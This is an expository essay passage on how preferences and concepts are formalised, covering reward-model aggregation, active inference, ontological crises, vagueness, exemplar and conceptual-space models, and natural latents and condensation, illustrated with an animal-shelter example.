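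*Diverging Preferences* (2024), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, examined why annotators disagree. The causes included vague requests, different tastes in style, different views about when a model should refuse, and mistakes. The paper reports that standard reward models fail to distinguish a preference everyone shares from one only a majority holds.

A single score for each outcome also settles the disagreement in a particular way. Suppose 60 per cent of the staff think a nervous dog is best off alone, next best with one calm dog, and worst off in the busy main run. The other 40 per cent rank the calm companion first, the main run second, and isolation last.

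| Option | Average share who prefer it to another option |
|---|---|
| Alone | 0.6 |
| One calm dog | 0.7 |
| Main run | 0.2 |

A reward model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons gives the calm companion the highest score, although 60 per cent of the staff would rather leave the dog alone. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that ordinary preference learning combines hidden differences between people using a voting rule called the Borda count, which can rank an option first even when a majority prefers another. They propose estimating a range of scores for each output so that the disagreement remains visible.

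The calm companion may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But a different option would win under majority rule, and the staff's answers don't determine which voting rule to use. A Bayesian model with a latent variable for each person's group could represent the split accurately, but its developers would still have to decide whose preferences count and how much.

### Preferences written as probabilities

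Active inference, the theory behind the agent that filled empty slots with new kinds of animal, represents preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes. A designer might give "quiet" a probability of 0.8 and "noisy" 0.2. For each plan, the agent calculates how far its forecast q is from this preferred distribution T:

risk = Σ q(o) log₂ [q(o) / T(o)]

When the agent plans, it minimises expected free energy, which is commonly written as this risk plus ambiguity. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about observations given the state of the world. Some versions also reward the agent for learning about its model.

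A plan that makes the kennel quiet 80 per cent of the time has a risk of zero, while one that makes it quiet all the time has a risk of 0.32 bits. If the plans are otherwise equal, the agent therefore chooses the one that leaves some noise. A designer who wants as much quiet as possible has to give "quiet" nearly all the probability. The 0.8 is also not the probability that quiet is acceptable, because the agent is certain of its preferences.

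In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), Champion, Bowman and colleagues object that papers on active inference have used one symbol, P(o), for both the preferred distribution and the model's forecast of what it will observe. If a litter of puppies arrives, for example, the agent should forecast more noise, but its preference for quiet usually stays the same. In a later version of the paper, they treat preferences as a target separate from the generative model, the agent's model of how outcomes arise.

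Separating them doesn't remove every difficulty. Suppose that the dogs are either calm or stressed, and that the kennel is quiet 60 per cent of the time when they are calm and 40 per cent of the time when they are stressed. If the target uses these same figures, a preference for quiet of 0.8 requires a preferred probability p of calm dogs such that

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.8

The solution is p = 2, which isn't a probability. Even permanently calm dogs would be quiet only 60 per cent of the time, so the preferred probability of quiet must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 to match any preference about whether the dogs are calm. Champion and colleagues show that a designer can freely choose preferences over observations only if each observation reveals the state exactly. They also prove that if the target and the model also agree on the probability of each state given each observation, the preferred and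 expected states must have the same probabilities, so the agent could want only what it already expected. They find this problem in older presentations of the theory but not in more recent ones.

These objections concern the derivations, and Champion and colleagues state that coherent active inference agents exist. In the kennel, an agent with the 0.8 preference can still compare plans. Keeping the dogs calm has a risk of 0.15 bits and leaving them stressed has a risk of 0.55 bits, so the agent keeps them calm.

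Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, defend putting preferences inside the model. They argue that adaptive behaviour depends on believing, perhaps falsely, that the future will match one's preferences. For example, we would have no reason to shop for ingredients if we didn't believe we would end up eating dinner. Preferences are explicitly part of the generative model in one of their two formulations and affect only the prior over plans in the other. The equations for updating beliefs have the same form in both.

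The dinner example isn't very convincing, because a person who wants dinner can go shopping because they forecast that it will make dinner more likely. If all the shops are closed, the forecast should change, but the person will still be hungry. In 2023, Friston and others offered a different defence, based on the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuations. Observations in such systems reveal states almost perfectly, so the conflict disappears. Champion and colleagues accept this result but point out that it leaves open the usual case, in which an agent's observations are uncertain.

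### Four versions of one goal

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how much the choice of preferred distribution matters. Their agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite corner in four moves. The agents always knew which square they were on but had to learn what their actions did. Six of the 256 possible plans reached the goal.

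Some agents had "hard" goals, with nearly all the preferred probability on one square. Others had "soft" goals, which spread it over several squares according to distance. Half the agents of each kind also had a separate preferred distribution for every step, which marked out a route. The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four types for 200 episodes.

All the agents with hard goals and a marked route succeeded from the eighth episode onwards. Agents with soft goals and a marked route took longer to learn and sometimes failed later. Without a marked route, the success rate dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60 per cent in most episodes. Among these agents, those with soft goals did slightly better than those with hard goals. The agents without a marked route also learned more about the grid and found all six ways across.

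The agents without a route had trouble partly because the risk formula can favour plans whose results are unknown. For example, the preferred distribution might give the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01.

| Forecast for one step | Risk in bits |
|---|---|
| Certainly on the goal square | 0.12 |
| Equally likely to be on any square | 2.75 |
| Certainly on a particular wrong square | 6.64 |

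A familiar plan that reaches the goal on the fourth move passes through three wrong squares, so its total risk is about 20 bits, compared with only 11 bits for a plan whose results are completely unknown. Other terms in the agent's calculation partly offset this difference, and the agents often succeeded because they combined many plans when choosing a move. With a marked route, each intermediate square is the preferred one at that step, so passing through it no longer adds to the familiar plan's risk.

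Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preferred distribution amounts to designing a reward function. That seems right, and it means that an agent hasn't inferred its goal just because the goal is written as a probability distribution. These agents were uncertain about how the grid worked but not about which square to reach. The designers could have made them uncertain about the goal by putting a prior over possible preferred distributions, but they would then also have had to specify what counts as evidence about the right one. How often the agent visits a square would be poor evidence, since common outcomes can be unacceptable.

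### When the categories change

Even a boundary that everybody accepts depends on the concepts used to state it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. He called this an ontological crisis. Stuart Armstrong later used the term "model splintering" for the more general problem of features and concepts that are well defined in one model but not in another.

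In the shelter example, the software has learned that no dog may go in the cat room. Once its model includes foxes, it has to either allow them in the room or keep them out. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine which, because it preserves a person's ranking of familiar consequences and gives no value to a new one. A preferred distribution doesn't either, because it needs a probability for "fox in the cat room", which the old distribution didn't include.

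De Blanc proposes, in outline, to match each new state with a mixture of old ones so that the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. The new state then gets the average value of the old states in the mixture. Suppose a dog in the cat room has a value of −10, a cat has a value of 0, and anything below −5 is unacceptable. If foxes behave 70 per cent like dogs and 30 per cent like cats overall, a fox in the cat room has a value of −7 and is unacceptable. But if the match is based only on predictions about injuries to cats, and foxes are only 10 per cent like dogs in this respect, the value is −1 and the fox is acceptable. Both calculations use the same observations of foxes, but they differ in which predictions somebody thought it important to preserve.

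Some questions about the foxes are ordinary empirical ones:

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Do foxes injure cats? | Records of foxes and cats kept together |
| Did the manager mean "dog" to include foxes? | Asking her, or looking at what she did with foxes before |
| If she had never thought of foxes, should the rule cover them? | A decision by her, which the injury records can inform |

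If she made the rule only to prevent injuries, records showing that foxes are harmless would settle the last question too. But she may also have wanted to spare the cats from stress, and because dogs caused both, she never had to say which mattered more. If foxes frighten cats but never bite them, her old decisions fit either priority. The software can represent uncertainty about what she will decide, and asking her is safer than extending the rule without her.

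A moral realist, who believes that moral facts don't depend on anyone's decisions, could reply that keeping foxes with cats is either acceptable or not, and that she and the software can both be uncertain which. A Bayesian model can assign probabilities to the two answers, but to update them it needs an observation that is more probable under one answer than the other. Injury records alone don't provide one, because the number of bites is the same whichever moral view is correct. People's considered judgements might, if they tend to match the moral facts. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people treat consensus as evidence about whether a moral claim is universally true. The modeller would still have to assume how reliable such judgements are, and nobody can check that assumption against cases where the moral facts are known independently.

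## Vague boundaries and accounts of concepts that are not Bayesian

Suppose the shelter has a separate yard for large dogs, and a dog arrives that weighs exactly 24 kg. The staff can record its breed, age and height, and even sequence its genome, but no measurement will tell them whether it is large, because "large" has no sharp boundary. The manager could set a limit, as she could decide about the foxes, but until she does, it is unclear what a probability that this dog is large would refer to.

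One response to vague boundaries is fuzzy logic, which gives every statement a degree of truth from 0 to 1. In a common version, the degree of "not A" is 1 minus that of A, and the degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the degrees of A and B. If the degree of "this dog is large" rises evenly from 0 at 20 kg to 1 at 30 kg, it is 0.4 at 24 kg and 0.5 at 25 kg.

A Bayesian can get the same numbers by assuming an unknown cut-off that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 30 kg, but the two approaches combine statements differently. Fuzzy logic gives "the 24 kg dog is large and the 25 kg dog isn't" a degree of truth of 0.4, the smaller of its two parts' degrees, 0.4 and 0.5. The cut-off model gives it a probability of zero, because any cut-off that makes the lighter dog large makes the heavier one large too. The cut-off model seems right here, but it assumes a hidden cut-off, and a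 vague word may not have one.

### Ngo's objections and the replies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that vagueness is a problem for Bayesian reasoning in general, because Bayesian reasoning assigns probabilities to propositions that are simply true or false. Most statements in ordinary language aren't simply true or false. In an example Ngo takes from David Chapman, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant.

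Ngo also argued that people should reason about models more than about separate propositions. In a model that treats the Earth as a sphere, it is exactly true that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, but it is only true to a degree that this model describes the Earth. He added that most scientific work is constructing models, and that Bayes's rule gives almost no guidance on how to do this. He wrote that if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one bit of usable evidence about how to unify quantum physics and general relativity, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. He would keep Bayesianism for cases where somebody has already constructed all the relevant models and exactly one is true. Ngo later wrote that he should have begun with models, which were his main point, and that most formal accounts of fuzzy truth seem pretty useless.

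John Wentworth, who works on the theory of concepts, replied that degrees of truth discard the interesting information. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away and it is 520, the error is 20 metres, which is more useful to know than a degree of truth. "Large" has different meanings in different contexts, and a single number doesn't show which one the speaker means. He recommended the usual Bayesian clustering models for categories with fuzzy edges.

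Ngo answered that sometimes there is no intended meaning to find. A friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may never have considered whether people who upload their minds to computers would count. Wentworth proposed a latent variable for the meaning of the sentence, which can stay uncertain even when someone knows every physical fact, including the state of the friend's brain. He took as a precedent a model of a gas in which each particle's velocity is a random draw from a bell curve whose variance is proportional to the temperature. Even someone who knows every velocity has to estimate the temperature. The estimate is uncertain by about 10 per cent with 200 velocity measurements and by about 0.1 per cent with two million, but the uncertainty never reaches zero.

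The gas example shows that probability theory allows such a variable. It is less helpful for understanding what the variable means, because a physicist could remove the uncertainty by defining temperature as the average energy of these particles, while any such definition of "large" would change the word's meaning.

Ngo later replied that vagueness doesn't obey the laws of probability at all. Suppose Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a probability of at least 0.8 and is certain that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre. He must then give at least 0.8 to "all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre", which is clearly false. A Bayesian can avoid this by separating two meanings of "sphere". If it means "round to within half a per cent", the Earth is a sphere, but the points on a sphere's surface need not be equally far from its centre.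 If it means a perfect sphere, the points must be equally far from the centre, but the Earth isn't a sphere. The false conclusion follows under neither meaning, so it can have a probability of zero.

This answers the example, but Ngo expected clever workarounds and thinks they miss the main difference, which is that uncertainty arises within a language while vagueness involves a choice between languages. The example of the 24 kg dog supports his view. If 40 per cent of the staff would call the dog large, then 0.4 is a good forecast of what the next person will say, and one can test it by asking. Once everybody has answered, there is nothing left to forecast, yet the dog is still a borderline case. A Bayesian model can therefore describe how people use a vague word, but it has no evidence to update on when the question is whether the dog is really large.

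The two sides disagree less about models than they appear to. Cross-validation already compares false models by the size of their errors, which fits both Ngo's view that a false model can still be close to the truth and Wentworth's view that closeness should be measured in suitable units.

### Whether clustering finds human categories

Another participant in the discussion objected that clustering gives the categories people use only if someone has chosen the features to produce them. Using the way people talk about animals as the features would copy the categories from people instead of deriving them. This objection is strong. For example, AXIOM treated a recoloured ball as a new type of object because colour was one of its features.

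"How much of a dog is it?" can mean how probable it is that the animal is a dog, or how typical a dog it is. A cluster model also separates these two meanings. In the two-curve model of snout lengths, an animal with a score of 10 was almost certainly a dog, but an extremely untypical one. The posterior measures only the probability. Typicality still matters for prediction, because an animal that is odd in one respect may well be odd in others.

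Abram Demski, who studies the foundations of reasoning, defended degrees of truth as a step in the right direction, for a different reason. A reasoner that can discuss whether its own statements are true can form the sentence "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. With degrees of truth, the sentence only needs a value x such that x = 1 − x, so it can be half true. Adding just a third truth value isn't enough, because "this sentence is either false or half true" creates a new paradox. Jan Łukasiewicz's logic avoids such paradoxes by using every value from 0 to 1 and requiring the value of a compound sentence to change continuously with the values of its parts. As a result, no sentence can sharply separate complete truth from values just below it. Quantifiers such as "all" reintroduce some of the problems, and Demski describes the known repair as rather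 complex.

This is a good reason to use degrees of truth in a language that describes itself. It doesn't help with the 24 kg dog, because "this dog is large" doesn't refer to its own truth, and the paradoxes don't determine whether the sentence's degree of truth should be 0.4 or 0.6.

### Prototypes and exemplars

Membership also comes in degrees in prototype and exemplar theories, which compare a new animal with a typical member of each category or with every remembered one. Both need a measure of similarity, and a common choice, due to Roger Shepard, falls exponentially with distance:

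s(x, y) = exp(−c × distance between x and y)

The constant c sets how quickly similarity fades. Nosofsky's exemplar model then adds up the similarities:

P(dog | x) = Σ s(x, each dog) / [Σ s(x, each dog) + Σ s(x, each cat)]

The two theories give different answers when a category has several clumps. Suppose the remembered cats weigh 4, 5 and 6 kg, the remembered dogs weigh 2, 3, 30 and 31 kg, c is 1, and a new animal weighs 3 kg. The average cat weighs 5 kg and the average dog 16.5 kg, so the prototype theory classifies the animal as a cat with near certainty. The exemplar theory gives a probability of 0.71 that it is a dog, because its weight is close to those of the two small dogs.

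The exemplar formula is also an exact application of Bayes's theorem. The average of the similarity curves around the remembered dogs estimates the likelihood, up to a constant that is the same for cats. The share of dogs among the remembered animals is the prior. Multiplying the two gives the sum in the formula. A prototype theory is equivalent to a simpler Bayesian model with one curve per category, and the similarity function determines the curve's shape. The table applies three versions to the snout scores, with cats centred at 0 and dogs at 2.

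| Model | P(dog) at −3 | P(dog) at 1.5 | P(dog) at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bell curves | 0.0003 | 0.73 | nearly 1 |
| Exponential similarity to each prototype, c = 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Bell curves, dogs twice as spread out | 0.66 | 0.60 | nearly 1 |

The first two models make almost the same predictions about ordinary animals but different predictions about very unusual ones. Here, the choice of curve matters more than the choice between "similarity" and "probability". The theories do predict different effects from extra examples in the same range, which widen a category in Nosofsky's basic model and narrow it under the size principle.

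### Conceptual spaces

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gives this geometry a more central role. In a conceptual space, each point represents a possible object, and objects that are closer together are more similar (Scholz, 2025, *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*). The standard example is colour, with dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness. To build a space, researchers ask people to rate the similarity of many pairs of items, then place the items so that the distances match the ratings as well as possible.

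A concept is a region of the space. Gärdenfors holds that natural concepts are convex, which means that anything between two members is also a member. One way to produce such regions is a Voronoi tessellation, which assigns each point to the nearest prototype. Suppose animals have scores for snout length x and body size y, with the cat prototype at (0, 0) and the dog prototype at (4, 2). The boundary is where the squared distances are equal:

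x² + y² = (x − 4)² + (y − 2)², which simplifies to 2x + y = 5

An animal at (2, 2) has 2x + y = 6, so it is a dog. If the staff add a fox prototype at (4, 0), the fox category covers every point with x above 2 and y below 1. An animal at (2.2, 0.5) changes from cat to fox, and one at (3, 0.5) changes from dog to fox. Somebody has to decide where the fox prototype goes, but the geometry then determines how much each old category loses, whereas reverse Bayesianism takes the same proportion from each.

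A Bayesian model with equal priors and identical round bell curves around the prototypes produces the same boundaries as the nearest-prototype rule. With curves of variance 1, its log-odds for dog over cat are 4x + 2y − 10, so it also gives the animal at (2, 2) a 0.88 probability of being a dog if dog and cat are the only categories. If dogs are nine times as common as cats, the Bayesian boundary moves to 2x + y = 3.9, but the Voronoi boundary doesn't move. The difference is larger when one category varies more than the other. In the last row of the table above, animals at both −3 and 10 are probably dogs and those in between are often cats, so the category "dog" isn't convex. The nearest-prototype rule would label the animal at −3 a cat. Experimenters could test which answer people give after learning categories of unequal spread.

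Conceptual spaces also suggest a reason to prefer "green" to "grue". A green emerald examined before time t and a blue one examined after it are both grue. A blue-green emerald examined at t is halfway between them in both colour and time, but it isn't grue, so the region for "grue" isn't convex. If "grue" and "bleen" were the ends of the colour dimension, though, the same argument would count against "green". Gärdenfors can reply that the dimensions come from people's similarity judgements, which a modeller can measure.

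The theory can accommodate vagueness too. If the staff have slightly different prototypes, they draw slightly different lines, and the animals between those lines are the borderline cases. Gärdenfors treats the spaces as tools for explanation and prediction and avoids the question of how real they are, so they are compatible with a Bayesian model and can supply the space in which its likelihoods are defined. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) describes such an approach, in which a concept's label is a random variable in a neural network that generates data from points in a latent space. The approach assumes that the domains, such as colour, are known in advance.

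### Concepts as vectors

Researchers who study language models often describe a concept as a direction in the network's activation space. The further an activation lies in the "dog" direction, the more strongly the text is about dogs. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) uses a simple latent-variable model of next-word prediction to study why networks might encode concepts this way.

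*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) connects these vectors to Bayesian posteriors. It supposes that latent concepts z₁, z₂ and so on generate both the text x and the words that follow, and proves that, under certain conditions, a network trained to predict the next word has activations of the form

activations = A × [log P(z₁ | x), log P(z₂ | x), …] + b

where A is a table of coefficients, b is a constant vector, and the list includes every value of each concept. If the theorem applies, moving along the "dog" direction changes the log-odds of "dog".

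The theorem assumes that the possible next words vary enough to reveal all the concepts and that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about them. It is therefore most secure where a posterior is least informative, and it does not cover a half-finished sentence that could be about a cat or a dog. The theorem also concerns the logarithms of the probabilities, whereas Shai and colleagues found that a linear map recovered the probabilities themselves in their small networks. Both results could hold, since activations have many dimensions, but they need to be tested separately.

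A direction also has no natural cut-off, so to turn it into a category, somebody has to choose how far along it an animal must lie. This brings back the problem of the 24 kg dog.

### Natural latents

A Bayesian model can have any latent variables that help it fit the data, and most of them would mean nothing to a person. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell ask which of these variables different minds could be expected to share. As *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* explains, they treat nearly every concept as a latent variable. Even a particular ball counts, because a person sees patterns of light and infers the ball. They describe minds as if they used such models, but don't expect to find tables of probabilities in a brain.

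Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent by two conditions on a set of observations:

- **Mediation:** the observations are independent of each other once one knows the latent.
- **Redundancy:** each observation alone is enough to work out the latent.

An example in *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) satisfies both. A fair coin selects a topic, either animals or tools. Each word in a short list is then chosen at random, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The table covers the first two words.

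| Latent variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | Yes | Yes |
| The first word itself | Yes | No, "dog" in second place doesn't reveal whether the first was "cat" |
| The topic and an unrelated coin toss | Yes | No |
| A constant | No | Yes |

Suppose that two Bayesian reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the two words, and that each has a latent that mediates between the words. By the theorem, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent must capture everything the words have in common. That includes Alice's latent if she can read it off either word, so Bob's latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob might use either word as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each word alone determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition. If both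 latents are natural, each can be translated into the other.

By this test, "cat" isn't a natural latent for the ears and pupils in the shelter. The kind of animal mediates between them, but the ears alone leave an average of 0.70 bits of uncertainty about the kind, and the pupils alone leave 0.39. But twenty features, each as informative as the ears and independent given the kind, would together leave less than 0.01 bits. So "cat" may be close to natural for two long lists of features, such as anatomy and behaviour, without being natural for any two individual features.

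The theorem tolerates small errors of this sort. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the error comes from coins that are almost fair. A vague category could be approximately redundant for the same reason, as long as borderline cases are rare.

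Natural latents partly answer the objection about choosing features. Stretching a scale or relabelling the colours changes the distances in a conceptual space, but it doesn't affect either condition as long as no information is lost. Whether a latent is natural still depends on how one divides the world into observations, and Alice and Bob have to agree on that division as well as on their predictions. A natural latent may not exist, and an exact one exists only if every observation gives the same value for some quantity and the observations are independent given that value. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that minds with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents when they exist, but they offer this as an intuition and prove only the results about translation. Latents also depend on the environment, and the environment of a language model trained mainly on text differs from a person's.

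### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows for many overlapping concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. Information shared by the answers to several questions should go in one notebook tagged with all of them, because otherwise the clerk fetches it twice when a visitor asks two of those questions.

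In the probabilistic version, the notebooks are latent variables and the amount of information is measured in bits. Kirchner's example has three words, which contain four bits altogether, one for the topic and one for each word.

| How the information is stored | Bits to recover word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed file | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
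| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Topic shared by all three | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The single file is as short as possible but wasteful for anyone who wants one word. Only the fourth arrangement is best for every question, a property Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. This arrangement separates out the topic, which is the concept a person would probably use.

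Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same data must match. For any latent together with all the more widely shared ones above it, each system's version is a function of the other's. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, with one shared latent and no further structure. Condensation also covers hierarchies, such as clusters within larger groups. But the conditions for perfection are strict, since every latent must be recoverable from any single observation it contributes to.

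Some data have no perfect or even approximately perfect condensation. One example is the results of two fair coin tosses, together with a third bit recording whether they match. Any two of these bits are independent, so no latent can be shared between them, and storing them separately takes three bits. But any two determine the third, so all three contain only two bits of information. Demski also points out that the theory leaves out how much computation is needed, and that the rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial.

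The uniqueness result weakens in less tidy cases. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers a random walk, where a position moves up or down one step at a time. One can summarise the walk by its positions at a few chosen moments, then at moments between those, and so on. Two people who choose different moments get different latents. Each latent in one summary depends on a few latents in the other, but they do not match one to one. The same post gives reasons to doubt that the colours in a visual scene will satisfy the stronger conditions. This seriously limits any attempt to show that "cat" is the only good way to organise photographs of cats.

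Kirchner used the score to compare features that two methods extract from neural networks. Sparse autoencoders find many directions, only a few of which are active at once, while principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. It also did better on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder split the choice into separate features for individual words. On random passages from the web, neither method did noticeably better than storing each word separately.

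He didn't test whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts, which he considers the biggest gap. He suggests training two autoencoders from different starting points and comparing their features. The features could match because the autoencoders share a design, so it would be more convincing if a quite different method found the same concepts.
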